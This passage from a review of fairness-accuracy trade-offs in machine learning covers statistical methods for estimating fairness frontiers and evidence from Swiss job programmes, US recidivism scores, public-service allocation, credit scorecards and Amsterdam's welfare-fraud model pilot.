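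The draft gives a complete test for this version, which, unusually, weights the records at random. A coin toss for each record decides whether it counts 1.5 times in estimating the contested rule's errors and 0.5 times in estimating the frontier, or the reverse. Without these weights, the usual approximation fails for a rule exactly on the frontier. The verdict in a close case can depend on the coin tosses, so the parties to a dispute should agree on the random seed beforehand. The software, the applications and the test for the version without assumptions are still in development.

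### A confidence band from one network

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, estimate a range for the smallest fairness gap that a chosen class of models can reach at each level of accuracy. To show why a range is needed, they score one network on two test splits of COMPAS. Between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, the curve from one split looks clearly worse than the other, although the model is the same.

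Their method trains one network to cover all trade-offs. The fairness weight λ is an extra input that rescales and shifts the values inside the network. Training draws λ at random and minimises the prediction loss plus λ times a smooth substitute for the gap. After training, entering any λ gives a classifier for that trade-off. Training took about 105 minutes, compared with roughly 100 minutes for each of the 40 networks that an ordinary method needs.

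The confidence limits come from calibration data, which are records kept out of training. Suppose that for one λ the classifier has an accuracy of 0.82 on 2,000 such records and a demographic parity gap of 0.06 between groups of 1,600 and 400. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, then gives 95% joint confidence that the true accuracy is above 0.79 and the true gap is below 0.136. Since this classifier belongs to the model class, the same confidence applies to 0.136 as an upper limit on the smallest gap attainable at an accuracy of 0.79. This limit is valid even if training went badly, although it may then be far too high. If the groups' approval rates are 0.30 and 0.24, limits based on the normal distribution are tighter, at 0.80 for accuracy and about 0.11 for the gap, but they are only approximately valid.

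The stated guarantee is for a given λ. To reach a required accuracy, the analyst has to search for a suitable λ, and if they use the calibration results to do so, they must correct for all the values they considered.

The lower limit needs an extra assumption because calibration data describe only the trained network. The data may show that its gap is at least 0.02, but an untried network with the same accuracy could have a gap of 0.01. Taufiq and colleagues therefore subtract Δ(h), the distance between the network's gap and the smallest gap possible at its accuracy. This distance is unknown, so they approximate it by training two more networks separately. If either one does better than the main network, they reduce the lower limit by the largest difference.

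That step changed only two of the 12 curves, which covered tabular data, photographs and online comments. At most 3% of any rival method's results fell below the lower limits, with adversarial training having the highest share. Adversarial training also had 45% of its results above the upper limits, compared with 2% for separately trained networks. The small number of results below the lower limits is encouraging evidence for those limits but not proof, since all the networks could share a weakness. Taufiq and colleagues prove that Δ(h) shrinks as training data grow, but only for a model that exactly minimises the training gap at a given accuracy. Gradient training does not ensure this but an exact solver can, so the result fits small trees better than the networks in the experiments.

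### Error rates for linear models

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies how far a trained model falls short of the frontier point its designer aimed for. The setting is linear regression with d features and squared error, where one model serves two groups. The designer minimises λ times one group's error plus (1 − λ) times the other's.

If the designer already knows how the features vary and correlate in each group, Fallah and colleagues find the estimator with the smallest worst-case loss. For uncorrelated, normally distributed features with the same spread in both groups, and outcome noise with a variance of 1, their result gives an average excess error of

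λ²·d/(n₁ − d − 1) + (1 − λ)²·d/(n₂ − d − 1).

With equal weights and groups of 400 and 50 records, the excess is 0.07 for 10 features and 0.19 for 20. The smaller group accounts for more than 90% of it in both cases. Doubling the number of features more than doubles the excess because the smaller group has few records relative to the number of features.

Having to estimate the features' variances and correlations as well adds an error that grows with the squared distance between the two groups' best coefficients, and this changes the best way to collect data. When the variances are known, more records should come from the group with the greater weight, noisier outcomes or more widely spread features. In one simulation, the best share for that group was 71%, close to the 73% the theory predicted. When the variances were unknown and the groups were very different, a nearly equal split was best.

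Estimation also moves errors between groups. It always raises the weighted total error, but in large samples a particular group can have close to a 50% chance of ending up with a lower error than intended. When that happens, the other group's weighted error rises by more than the first group's falls. In simulations, designers who put nearly all the weight on one group got models closer to the middle of the frontier than the ones they had chosen.

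One theorem covers every λ at once, so it still holds if the designer picks a trade-off after looking at the whole curve. With high probability, the distance between the intended and the actual pair of errors is at most a constant times the sum, over the groups, of

√((d + ln(8/δ′))/n) + (d + ln(8/δ′))/n,

where n is the group's size and δ′ is the main part of the failure probability. Once n is large, halving this bound takes four times as much data. The constant depends on the population, so the theorem does not give a ready-made margin. With 10 features and δ′ = 0.05, it requires at least 61 people in each group, which excludes the group of 50.

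### Estimating the outer limit from probabilities

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the Bayes-optimal frontier, which is the frontier for models of unlimited complexity. The method uses only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability of a positive outcome, so it doesn't need the features. For an image, the soft label could be the share of annotators who chose a label.

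Without a fairness limit, the lowest possible error is the average of min(c, 1 − c), where c is the soft label. For example, soft labels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give an error of (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2. With a fairness limit, Sharma and colleagues use the group thresholds described in the theory section, which they estimate on one part of the data before measuring error and gap on the other.

The bias of these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the number of records needed for a precision of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². For the error, their theorem guarantees this precision with 18/ε² × ln(6/δ′) records in the part of the data used for measurement. With δ′ = 0.05, that is about 34,000 records for a precision of 5 percentage points and 215,000 for 2 points. These worst-case figures are sufficient but not necessary, and many samples of ordinary size will give more precise estimates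 than the theorem guarantees.

On synthetic data, images and the Adult data, the estimated frontier lay below the results of three methods for training fair classifiers. A fourth method often gave a lower curve for demographic parity, but it optimises a different lower bound. The soft labels for Adult came from a logistic regression, so the accuracy of that frontier depends on the accuracy of the regression's probabilities. If the regression is overconfident, the estimated frontier is too low. For example, where the true probability is 0.8 and the regression gives 0.9, the estimated error is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

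### Adding a size limit

None of these studies traces a frontier at several size limits, although some of the methods could be adapted to do so.

| Method | Models covered | Size limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Molinari | every rule based on the features | none |
| *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* | every rule based on the features | none |
| Taufiq and colleagues | any chosen class, tested on neural networks | fits the definition, but not compared across sizes |
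| Fallah and colleagues | linear models with d features | d enters the error bounds, but no frontier across values of d |
| Sharma and colleagues | every rule based on features and group | none |

Liu and Molinari note that their estimator can be adapted wherever the attainable errors form a convex set, but the errors attainable with small trees do not generally form one. Choosing randomly between trees would make the set convex, but a random choice between two 7-node trees leaves 14 nodes to explain. The formula for the support function also lets the decision change with every combination of features, which a small tree cannot do. The confidence band is easier to adapt, because its upper limit is valid for any model. Using one network for all trade-offs is riskier when the network is small, because the underlying theory assumes ample capacity.

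In the meantime, an analyst can estimate a separate curve for each size. The analyst fixes the size limits and fairness tolerances in advance, uses training and validation records to choose one model for each combination of limit and tolerance, and then scores all the chosen models once on the same held-out people.

Testing models on the same people makes comparisons between them much more precise. Suppose a 7-node tree and a 15-node tree have errors of 0.27 and 0.24 on the same 1,500 held-out people, and give different predictions for 9% of them. Only those 9% affect the comparison, so the standard error of the 0.03 difference is 0.008. If each tree were tested on a separate sample of 1,500, the standard error would be 0.016.

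To test whether fairness adds more error at one model size than at another, the analyst needs four models, one with and one without the fairness limit at each size. Each person gets a score, which is the extra mistake the limit causes in the small model minus the extra mistake it causes in the large one. The average score is how much more error the limit adds in the small model than in the large one. Suppose it is 0.03 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,500 people, the standard error is 0.013, and the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.055.

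But three size limits and two tolerances allow six such comparisons, and the chance of at least one false finding grows with each. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.64. The interval then runs from −0.004 to 0.064, so the data no longer show a difference. The correction is somewhat too strict when comparisons share models and people. Resampling the held-out people many times and recomputing all six differences together can give narrower intervals. Sharma and colleagues note that such a correction works for trade-off weights fixed in advance, but not directly for weights that an algorithm picks based on earlier results.

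These intervals apply only to the chosen models, so they do not account for the possibility that the search missed better models of the same size.

The analyst must also check whether the models meet their fairness tolerances on the held-out people. Including the gaps of the six fairness-limited models brings the total to 12 intervals and the multiplier to 2.87. If the gap is in true positive rates and the groups contribute 400 and 50 people, as in the first example, the margin is plus or minus 0.18. That is too wide to show whether a model meets a tolerance of 0.02 or 0.05, even if the comparison of errors were precise.

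## Evidence from administrative records and real decisions

Public agencies keep records of whom they selected for a training course, an inspection or release from jail, and often of what happened next. Researchers use these records to estimate what a different rule would have achieved. Nearly all the results in this section are estimates of this kind. The exceptions come from two risk scores that US courts already used, a few field trials, and a welfare model that Amsterdam tried on real applicants in 2023.

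### Swiss programmes for unemployed people

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, simulated rules for assigning unemployed people to programmes. They used data on 64,262 people aged 24 to 55 from the German-speaking cantons who were on the Swiss unemployment register in 2003. Each person could receive no programme, help with job search, a vocational, computer or language course, or a place in an employment programme. The outcome was the number of months in work during the following 31 months.

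The records show how each person fared under only one option, so Bearth and colleagues had to estimate the other five. They trained a causal forest, a set of decision trees that estimates treatment effects, on 40% of the sample to predict each person's months in work under each option. They used another 40% to fit the assignment rules and the last 20% to evaluate them. The predictions are reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the person's job prospects.

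The interpretable rule is a policy tree, a decision tree in which each end point assigns a programme. An exact search finds the tree with the highest average predicted outcome. All the trees had depth 3, which allows at most seven questions. These could concern age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree.

Fairness here means demographic parity across four groups defined by gender and nationality, so assignment does not depend on either. Before fitting the tree, the researchers replaced each feature with the person's rank within their own group. A split at the 40th percentile of earnings might then correspond to 25,000 francs for foreign women and 48,000 for Swiss men, so the final tree uses a separate threshold for each group. Many people tie on a yes-or-no feature such as having a degree, so the final tree may divide them by lottery. The method adjusts one feature at a time,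 so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. The preferred version also adjusts the predicted outcomes in the same way.

The table gives average months in work and Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Rule | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Unrestricted: best predicted programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
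| Unrestricted, with predictions adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree that can use gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that cannot use them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Interpretable and fair tree | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

If two groups were the same size and a fifth of all people were in vocational courses, a V of 0.459 would mean that the shares of each group in those courses differed by about 37 percentage points. A V of 0.077 would mean a difference of about 6 points.

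Replacing the unrestricted rule with a tree loses 0.27 months of work per person, or about eight days. Making the tree fair loses another 0.03 months, less than a day. The last row of the table shows why this second loss is so small. A tree can always send everyone to the computer course, which is perfectly fair, and the best tree improves on that by only 0.04 months, so requiring fairness could not have lost more than that.

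Making the rules fair removed about three quarters of the tree's advantage over assigning everyone to the computer course, and 7% of the unrestricted rule's. When Bearth and colleagues counted only the last 12 months, the losses were 15% and 4%. This suggests that fairness reduced the simple rule's advantage more, but the evidence is weak because the differences are hundredths of a month, the results have no standard errors, and the two fair rules reached different levels of parity.

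The fair tree is also larger. When it is written in terms of actual ages and earnings, it becomes a separate depth-3 tree for each of the four groups, with up to 63 nodes in total instead of 15. The loss in employment may therefore be small partly because the fair tree is more complex. The study did not compare different depths, so it cannot show how the loss in employment from fairness changes with tree size.

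### Who gained and who lost

The average also does not show the changes for individuals. Bearth and colleagues compared the fair tree with the tree that could not use gender or nationality and grouped people by the change in their predicted months of work.

| Group | People | Average change in months | Average age | Past earnings (francs) | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loss | 185 | −2.16 | 42 | 25,671 | 62% |
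| Moderate loss | 392 | −1.00 | 42 | 27,756 | 42% |
| No change | 10,688 | 0.00 | 36 | 43,965 | 58% |
| Moderate gain | 399 | +0.93 | 42 | 27,246 | 47% |
| Strong gain | 196 | +1.97 | 43 | 28,049 | 43% |

Under the fair tree, about 5% of people lost and 5% gained, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Both groups were older than the unaffected majority and had earned much less, so the tree redistributed opportunities among people with weak job prospects. It did not shift employment from men to women, since women made up 57% of those who lost and 54% of those who gained. Of the people who lost the most, 30% lived in a big city, compared with 10% of those who gained the most.

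These results are predictions from a simulation that ignores budgets, and no one was assigned to a course based on them. Every simulated rule puts everyone in a programme, whereas caseworkers gave no programme to 74.5% of people and sent only 1.4% to computer courses. Putting everyone in a programme probably accounts for most of the gain of more than three months over the caseworkers, since sending everyone to the same course achieves nearly all of it.

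### Recidivism scores in Florida and Kentucky

An earlier study, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), measured more directly how much accuracy simpler models lose. It used records of 1,954 people from Broward County, Florida, and about 250,000 from Kentucky. It compared new models, tested only on past records, with two scores in use, COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The table shows the AUC for predicting any new offence within two years.

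| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression, many features | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Single decision tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Arnold PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not available |

In Wang and colleagues' study, the loss of accuracy from using a simple model depended on how simple it had to be. They conclude that interpretable models involve no practical loss of accuracy, which holds for the explainable boosting machine. This model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few pairs of features. A person can inspect every curve, but the model may use all the features. The points table is far simpler. Kentucky's gives one point each for having at least two, three and five prior arrests, and totals of 0, 1, 2 and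 3 correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. In both places, the points table's AUC was about 5 points lower than the best model's.

The study imposed no fairness limit, so it cannot show how much such a limit would reduce accuracy. It checked calibration and equal AUC in Kentucky, where the groups were large enough. Calibration means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. For general reoffending, both interpretable models were approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants, but for violent reoffending the explainable boosting machine was not. The boosting machine's AUC was 0.742 for Black defendants and 0.751 for white defendants, and the points table's was 0.705 and 0.708. Models did worse on the small remaining racial group, with an AUC of 0.620 for the points table. Neither property implies equal error rates, because a single cut-off can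 still flag many more people in one group.

Enforcing fairness now interferes much less with interpretability than it did in 2020, when Wang and colleagues wrote that it usually required transformations that made a model impossible to interpret. Exact solvers can impose fairness limits directly on small trees and scoring systems, and the Swiss method converts its adjusted features back into ordinary units.

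Moving a model to another place reduced accuracy more than choosing a moderately simple model did. In Broward, the complex and linear models trained in Kentucky had AUCs 3.5 to 6.0 points lower than models trained there.

More complex models can also change who bears the burden of a decision. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, 2022) simulated the selection of US taxpayers for audit using records from 2010 to 2014. More flexible models selected fewer high-income and more middle-income taxpayers than simpler models did. Fairness here depends on whether the tax authority treats taxpayers with different incomes appropriately, which parity between groups does not measure.

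### Programmes with a fixed number of places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four programmes that could help only some of the people or places in need.

| Programme | Places | Groups compared | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | race and ethnicity | field evaluation under way at the time |
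| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | some of 4,500 properties | richer and poorer areas | four-month field trial in 2017 |
| Support against school dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 students | students old for their grade, and others | past records only |
| Crowdfunding for US schools | 1,000 projects | poorer and richer schools | past records only, without the organisation's involvement |

San Jose's trial confirmed that the model predicted violations accurately. In all four cases, models with and without a fairness adjustment were compared using past records.

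Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted need, and fairness as equal recall (the true positive rate) across groups. They ranked everyone by a model's score, then chose a cut-off for each group that equalised recall while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one, as an agency would have to.

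Without the adjustment, recall was 50% to 250% higher in the favoured group, depending on the programme. In Johnson County, recall in the chosen models was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the adjustment made it nearly equal. Average precision changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four programmes. These changes in precision were not statistically significant, but they may not have been zero. A one-point drop would mean five fewer people in need among 500 places, or 100 fewer students among 10,000.

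A more complex method, which chose the best model for each group separately and combined the results, did no better. For Hispanic people, who were 11% of the Johnson County data, it left larger and more variable disparities than a single model with adjusted cut-offs, probably because choosing a model using data on so few people leads to overfitting. The candidate models ranged from single decision trees to random forests, but the published comparison does not report results for simple and complex models separately.

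Later work on homelessness services found similar results. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) used past records to simulate the allocation of housing support and found that fairness constraints barely reduced average outcomes. The choice of constraint still mattered to particular groups. Equalising outcomes across racial groups gave people in the smallest category, "Other", far fewer places than other groups.

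### Why the losses look small

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that fairness can be improved with little loss of accuracy when the list is short, because people with the predicted need are common on both sides of the cut-off. In an invented example, an outreach programme with 500 places replaces 40 people from one group, each with a 50% chance of being in need, with 40 from another, each with a 46% chance. On average it reaches 1.6 fewer people in need, so precision falls by 0.3 points. If the groups contain 600 and 200 people in need, recall falls by 3.3 points in the first and rises by 9.2 in the second, which narrows the gap between them by 12.5 points.

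The result depends on the model working well for both groups. If the next 40 people in the second group had only a 10% chance of being in need, precision would fall by 3.2 points and that group's recall would rise by 2 points. Rodolfa and colleagues also expected fairness to lower precision more on longer lists, but precision in Johnson County hardly changed at any list length they tried. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) begins to turn their explanation into a theorem. It also points out that practitioners rarely require exact equality, which makes the constraints easier to meet.

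Measuring losses by the error rate across the whole population also makes them look smaller. If selection for 500 places makes five fewer correct choices, it makes ten more mistakes, because five people are wrongly selected and five others are wrongly overlooked. In a population of 10,000, those ten mistakes raise the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

Rodolfa and colleagues also used a separate cut-off for each group, which in theory closes a gap in true positive rates with the least loss of accuracy. Many benchmark methods do not use group cut-offs. An agency that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions cannot assume that its losses would be as small as those in Johnson County.

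Simple models lose little here largely because a few facts carry most of the available information, which leaves little for a larger model to add. In Kentucky, three questions about prior arrests do almost as well as the PSA, and in the Swiss data, one computer course does almost as well as the best tree.

The loss from a fairness constraint can still be large when places are limited. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) capped interventions at 25% of people on three benchmark datasets. On income data, a rule with equalized odds had a recall of 26%, compared with 25% for choosing at random. The paper's own rule reached 70%, with a gap of 25 points between groups. On COMPAS, the equalized odds rule did no better than chance.

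These results conflict with those of Rodolfa and colleagues less than they seem to. Equalized odds is a stricter condition than equal recall, and the results also depend on the particular rules. On diabetes records, the paper's own rule had a recall of 44% with a gap between groups of less than one percentage point, so near-equal recall did not require choosing almost at random. The demographic parity rule had a recall of 0.6% on those records because it selected only 0.9% of people and left nearly all the places unused.

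### Credit scorecards

Lenders have long built scorecards from binned features, such as ranges of account balance. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, use one formula to measure both how well a feature predicts default and how much it reveals about a person's group. The formula is called information value:

IV = Σ (Pⱼ − Qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ/Qⱼ),

where Pⱼ and Qⱼ are the shares of two populations that fall into bin j. For prediction, the populations are borrowers who repay and borrowers who default. For fairness, they are two demographic groups.

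If 70% of repayers and 40% of defaulters have a balance above some level, the predictive value of the balance is 0.3 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.38. If 60% of one demographic group and 50% of the other are above the same level, the demographic value is 0.04. The balance therefore separates repayers from defaulters much better than it separates the two groups. Finer bins can raise both values, so a simpler scorecard with coarser bins may also reveal less about group membership.

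Sudjianto and Burakov then apply the constraint method to the whole scorecard. They maximise its predictive value while capping its demographic value at each of nine levels between 0.1 and 3.0. Tightening the cap reduced predictive power only slightly at first, but strict caps reduced it a lot. They suggest choosing the most predictive scorecard whose approval ratio between groups is at least 0.8.

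The experiment used 20,000 synthetic records, not a lender's files, so the shape of this frontier depends on how the authors generated the data. The search could also miss better scorecards, because the authors maximise a convex function. They say convexity ensures a global optimum, but that holds only when minimising. Without a fairness limit, three kinds of scorecard had test AUCs between 0.82 and 0.84, but all three treat each feature separately, so the comparison does not include a complex model.

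The German and Taiwanese credit datasets behind several earlier results describe real borrowers, but the models in both cases are simulations, and the records cover people who had already obtained credit.

### When a model meets real decisions

Amsterdam tested whether a fairness adjustment would still work in live use with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city scheduled the pilot for April to July 2023. The model was an explainable boosting machine, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The same type of model did well in Kentucky. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants and visit them at home, but a flag did not automatically lead to rejection.

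Amsterdam found ethnic bias in early tests of its model and revised it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the revised model was biased again in the pilot and no more effective than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) adds that the remaining biases included one against women. The pilot shows that a model can pass its tests on past records and fail with new applicants, though one pilot cannot show how often this happens.

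Old records also don't show how people will respond to a model. Wang and colleagues cite Stevenson's study of Kentucky judges who used the PSA. Racial disparity in pretrial release seemed to grow after the PSA was introduced, although release increased by similar amounts for Black and white defendants in the same county. Judges in different counties applied the scores differently, and white defendants benefited more overall, which could have happened even with a perfectly calibrated score.

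A policy's scale can also change its results. The Swiss fair tree sends 81% of people to computer courses. Estimates based on the few who took such a course in 2003 cannot show how much a course would help if most unemployed people had the same certificate.

A model can also predict need accurately without identifying who would benefit from help. In Johnson County, a selection counted as correct if the person was booked into jail within a year, whether or not outreach could have prevented it. The Swiss study estimates benefit, but its estimates depend on the assumption that the records contain everything relevant.

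Missing outcomes affect some of these programmes more than others. Schools record dropouts whether or not a student received support, but housing inspectors find violations only in buildings they visit. Random selection fills this gap. Black's data include the US tax authority's random audits, so they contain results for people whom no risk model would have picked.
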